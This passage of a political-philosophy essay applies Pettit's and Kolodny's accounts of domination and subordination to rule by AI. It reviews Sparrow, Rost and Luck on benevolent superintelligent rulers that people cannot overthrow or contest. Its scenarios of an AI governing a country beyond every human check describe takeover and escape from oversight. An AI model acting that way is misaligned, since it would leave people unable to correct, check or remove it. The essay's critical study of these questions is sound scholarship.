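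Mill also considers a despot who holds back like this, and allows a free press, local self-government and even elected councils. He accepts that this would remove many of the evils of despotism but thinks it could not last. Public opinion would sooner or later turn against the ruler. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. Otherwise, he would have to suppress his critics or live in lasting conflict with his people, which he would eventually lose.

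That prediction assumes a ruler who needs the people. An AI controller who needed nothing from them could ignore hostile newspapers indefinitely, so AI might make the indulgent despotism more stable than Mill thought possible. But on Mill's account, complaints with no practical use would not give people much reason to think.

### Dominated without knowing it

Mill says that even under such a ruler, people could never forget that they were free only because the ruler allowed it. They would be "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". Pettit argues that forgetting would make no difference, because a person can be dominated without being aware of it. He says that someone who finds out only afterwards will recognise that she was not fully free at the time.

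Suppose that for ten years a company can stop any resident's payments whenever it likes, but tells nobody and never does it. It then gives up the power and publishes the records. A resident who reads them learns that she spent ten years at the company's mercy. She never worried about the company or tried to please it, so the character argument does not apply to her. On Pettit's view, she still has a complaint, because the company dominated her. But if nobody at the company knew that the software could stop payments, the company could not have chosen to stop them, and so it did not dominate her.

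Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, along with threats and force. A company that could use its chatbots to lie to residents about their rights would therefore have the power to interfere with their choices, even if it had never done so.

A controller cannot end the domination by resolving to behave well, since it could change its mind. Pettit looks to law instead, and compares its protection to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them. The protection need not be absolute, as long as people can pass his eyeball test, which requires that they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He also allows that social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful as well as law does.

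Pettit distinguishes a government's power to stop people leaving, its power to treat like cases differently, and its power to choose the general rules at will. A published formula would remove only the second, because the controller could still decide next year that the formula should pay half as much. Pettit thinks that citizens avoid domination by a state only if they share fairly equally in controlling it, so that people who lose a decision have reason to regard it as "tough luck" and not as a sign of ill will. Residents whose district lost its hospital after a fair vote might see the loss that way. If the controller had closed the hospital by itself, they would have to trust that its motives were good.

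The number of dependants hardly matters to the complaint about domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives slavery, tyrants' power over their subjects, and men's power over women in patriarchal societies as standard examples of domination. The complaint therefore needs much less adjustment than the complaint about cunning to apply to a whole country.

### Kolodny on being beneath someone

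The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks this gets the objection slightly wrong. He argues that people mind having a superior more than they mind being exposed to another person's will. In *The Pecking Order*, a short account of his 2023 book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) says that many familiar political ideas make sense only if there is a distinctive objection to being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, a condition he calls *subordination*.

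In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) replies to his critics that only human beings can be above or below each other in this way. Someone can be your superior by having power or authority over you, by having more power over other people than you have, or by enjoying more respect than you without deserving it. The inequality must also affect an actual relationship. According to Pettit's account of Kolodny's book, this can happen if the stronger party uses or welcomes the power, for example by "accepting placating gifts", or if the weaker party feels, or pretends to feel, fear or gratitude.

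Flattery plays a different part in Pettit's theory than in Kolodny's. For Pettit, a resident who flatters the controller may be responding to domination, but the flattery is not part of the domination. For Kolodny, a display of gratitude, even an insincere one, can help to make her the controller's inferior. On his view, a country without flattery would be more equal, and would not just look more equal. Sincere thanks count too, so residents who never flattered the controller could still be subordinate to it if they felt grateful every month that the money had arrived.

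Pettit thinks this asks too little of the law. He imagines Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, as full of goodwill towards his wife Nora and perhaps sorry to have legal power over her. Pettit says that would solve Nora's problem if the problem were subordination. That doesn't seem to follow, because by his own summary the weaker party's submission can be enough for subordination. If Nora is grateful to Torvald for not using his power, she is still his inferior, however much he regrets having it. But Pettit is right that the subordination could end without any change in the law, if Torvald gave up every superior attitude and Nora stopped being grateful, even though she would still need his permission to do as she liked.

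Kolodny thinks inequality is not always objectionable. It can be tempered if it is brief, covers only part of life or is easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship. Wilson's (2024) review of *The Pecking Order* describes further conditions for states and firms. Officials should have no more discretion than their job requires, and the people under them should have an equal opportunity to influence what they do. An AI controller's power would be hard to temper because it would be lasting, would cover most of life and might be impossible to escape.

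Suppose a scrupulous controller lives on the same payment as everyone else, decides only for public reasons, and follows the advice of an assembly in which all residents have an equal say, though no law obliges her to do any of this. Pettit finds it unclear whether Kolodny's conditions must be imposed on officials from outside or whether officials can meet them by conscience alone. If conscience is enough, this controller is no longer anyone's superior. But on Pettit's own view she still dominates everyone, because she could dismiss the assembly at any time.

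### A person, a company and an AI

The two views give different answers for different kinds of ruler. The table's verdicts are inferences from the two philosophers' definitions, not their own statements about AI.

| Who rules | Domination (Pettit) | Subordination (Kolodny) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, openly | Yes, unless residents can check her | Yes, unless something tempers it |
| One person, without residents knowing | Yes | Probably not |
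| A company with one dominant owner | Yes, by the company | Yes, to the owner |
| A company in which every resident has one vote | Only if it can act at will against some of them | Probably not |
| An AI that no person directs | Yes, if it is an agent | No |

Kolodny thinks it is confused to rank a person below a collective body such as a company, but residents can still be inferior to the people behind a company or a state. The table includes one company with a dominant owner and another with equal votes. Even if both paid everyone exactly the same amounts, only residents of the first would have a superior.

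On Pettit's view, if a majority of voters could have their company cut off the residents of one valley whenever they liked, the company would dominate the valley, even if everyone had an equal vote. Constitutional limits could prevent this.

The views differ most about an AI that no person directs. Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal across changing circumstances, guided by its representation of the world. He uses this definition to explain how a council can be an agent, but an AI that ran a country would surely meet it. So if nobody could change what the AI systems rewarded in the economy Amodei imagined, those systems could dominate everybody in it. A fixed payment formula with no goals could ruin people, as the weather can, but it would not dominate them.

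Under Kolodny's theory, nobody would be beneath such an AI. Some of its subjects might still be beneath others, if the AI gave those others power over them or taught everyone to look up to those others. If it treated all its subjects alike, they would need a different complaint, such as that it harmed them or gave them less than they were due. According to Pettit, Kolodny also grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, but thinks that having a human superior is more obviously wrong.

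This case helps to separate the two theories in a way that slavery does not. A slave is both exposed to another person's will and that person's inferior, so either theory can explain why slavery is wrong. Many people would probably find it less humiliating to live at the mercy of an AI than of a neighbour, which supports Kolodny, but they would have just as much reason to want a lawyer. Equal treatment can also be less respectful than it sounds. Branford, in *Dehumanising Borders*, objects to AI in border controls on grounds of equality between persons, the same value that might seem to favour replacing officials with machines.

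Kolodny also objects that domination, as Pettit defines it, is everywhere. Any large enough group of people could get together and interfere with you, so you are always under somebody's power. Pettit answers that a group that might form is different from an existing group that can interfere. Hostile customers in a café dominate you if each of them knows that the others would back him in throwing you out, but strangers who might one day conspire don't dominate you.

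Some philosophers answer the objection by making inequality part of the definition of domination. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that another person's ability to interfere counts only if it rests on a lasting inequality of power. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that if equals can dominate each other, it no longer makes sense to describe domination as being unable to look others in the eye. Kolodny replies that the structural account has become a theory of social hierarchy under another name. The dispute matters rather little for AI controllers, because a controller that runs a country's income, hospitals and police already exists as an agent, knows what it can do, and has far more power than any resident.

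### Friendly masters

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) draws on Pettit's earlier work to argue that even a benevolent ruling AI would enslave people. He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about AI far more intelligent than humans try to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that a pet with a kind owner is still free to run about only because the owner allows it.

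Sparrow considers the possibility that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it. Governments also consult people, he says, but the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to overthrow it. He argues that the AI would have to be incapable of harming people, even if it never wanted to. He doubts that anybody could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that something so limited would really be an agent.

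Sparrow predicts that people would have "a strong incentive to pander to" the AI to make it less likely to turn against them, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the AI would react. He thinks many women and employees would recognise this from their dealings with people who have power over them.

Sparrow's claim that the AI would be a master does not depend on whether anyone would pander to it. The prediction that people would do so is much less certain. Dogs learn to please because owners reward the dogs that please them, but a friendly AI might look after everyone equally well, however they spoke to it. If people feared that a programming fault might turn it against them, politeness would not protect them. Some would be polite to it anyway, out of superstition.

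Institutions that restrain human rulers might not work on such an AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates people who cannot effectively contest what it does. He compares it with a central bank. Few legislators can follow the bank's reasoning in detail, but they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its head and appoint a new one, so if one check is weak the others may hold. Every check on a mind far beyond human understanding would fail at once, because each requires someone able to judge its work and nobody would be. Tocqueville trusted courts and newspapers to protect people from their guardians, but a judge who cannot follow the AI's reasons cannot tell whether it has exceeded its powers.

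Rost concludes that non-domination under such a permanent gap requires new political theory, and that better institutions will not secure it. A human controller poses less of a problem, because residents can understand greed and favouritism without understanding the software. They would lose some of this advantage if the controller acted on AI advice it could not understand.

Another philosopher, Morgan Luck, objects in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that Sparrow's argument would also count against a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God's goodness does not prevent domination, since Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. God cannot want to do evil, but few people conclude that God is not an agent. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument against friendly AI should also hope that God does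 not exist. Luck expects many people, including some who don't believe in God, to reject that conclusion.

Luck avoids this problem by denying that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that a friendly AI gives people such power and luxury that, despite its efforts, they become decadent and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. They succeed unless the AI can act against their wishes and stop them. Luck thinks the future in which it can stop them is clearly better, even though it dominates them there. He says we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have under a ruler who would interfere only when that was right. His everyday example is parents, since few people would want to strip them of all unchecked power over their children.

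The story about the aliens helps Mill as well as Luck. In it, people who lived in comfort under a benevolent superhuman power became so corrupt that only the power could restrain them. Luck blames the technology for this, not the dependence, but the power had managed their lives well without improving them, which was Mill's objection to good despots. The example of parents has a similar weakness. Parents bring their children up to do without them, and Tocqueville complained that the guardian would not do this for its subjects. Luck says that the comparison with children has limits and that he is not claiming adults need a ruler.

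Luck also accepts Sparrow's central claim that the friendly AI would dominate people and make them less free. He argues only that this might be worth it. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, so they disagree mainly about how much benefit would justify the loss of freedom. God is the best possible case for a dominator, because God is perfectly good by definition. An AI's developers would have to produce that goodness by training, and Luck says he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. The comparison with God would fit a company or a president much less well.

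But suppose an AI ruler were as good as Luck's argument requires. Sean Donahue argues that common objections to rule by the wisest may not apply to AI. Such rule would still be flawed, in Stone's summary of his paper, because it would deny peoples the opportunity for "collective moral achievement". The campaign against British slavery, for example, took decades of petitions, sermons and defeats in Parliament, as well as revolts by the enslaved. An AI ruler might have freed everyone almost immediately. That would have been far better for the enslaved, and no argument about character could justify making them wait. But the British public would have had no part in it, and might not have understood why it was right.
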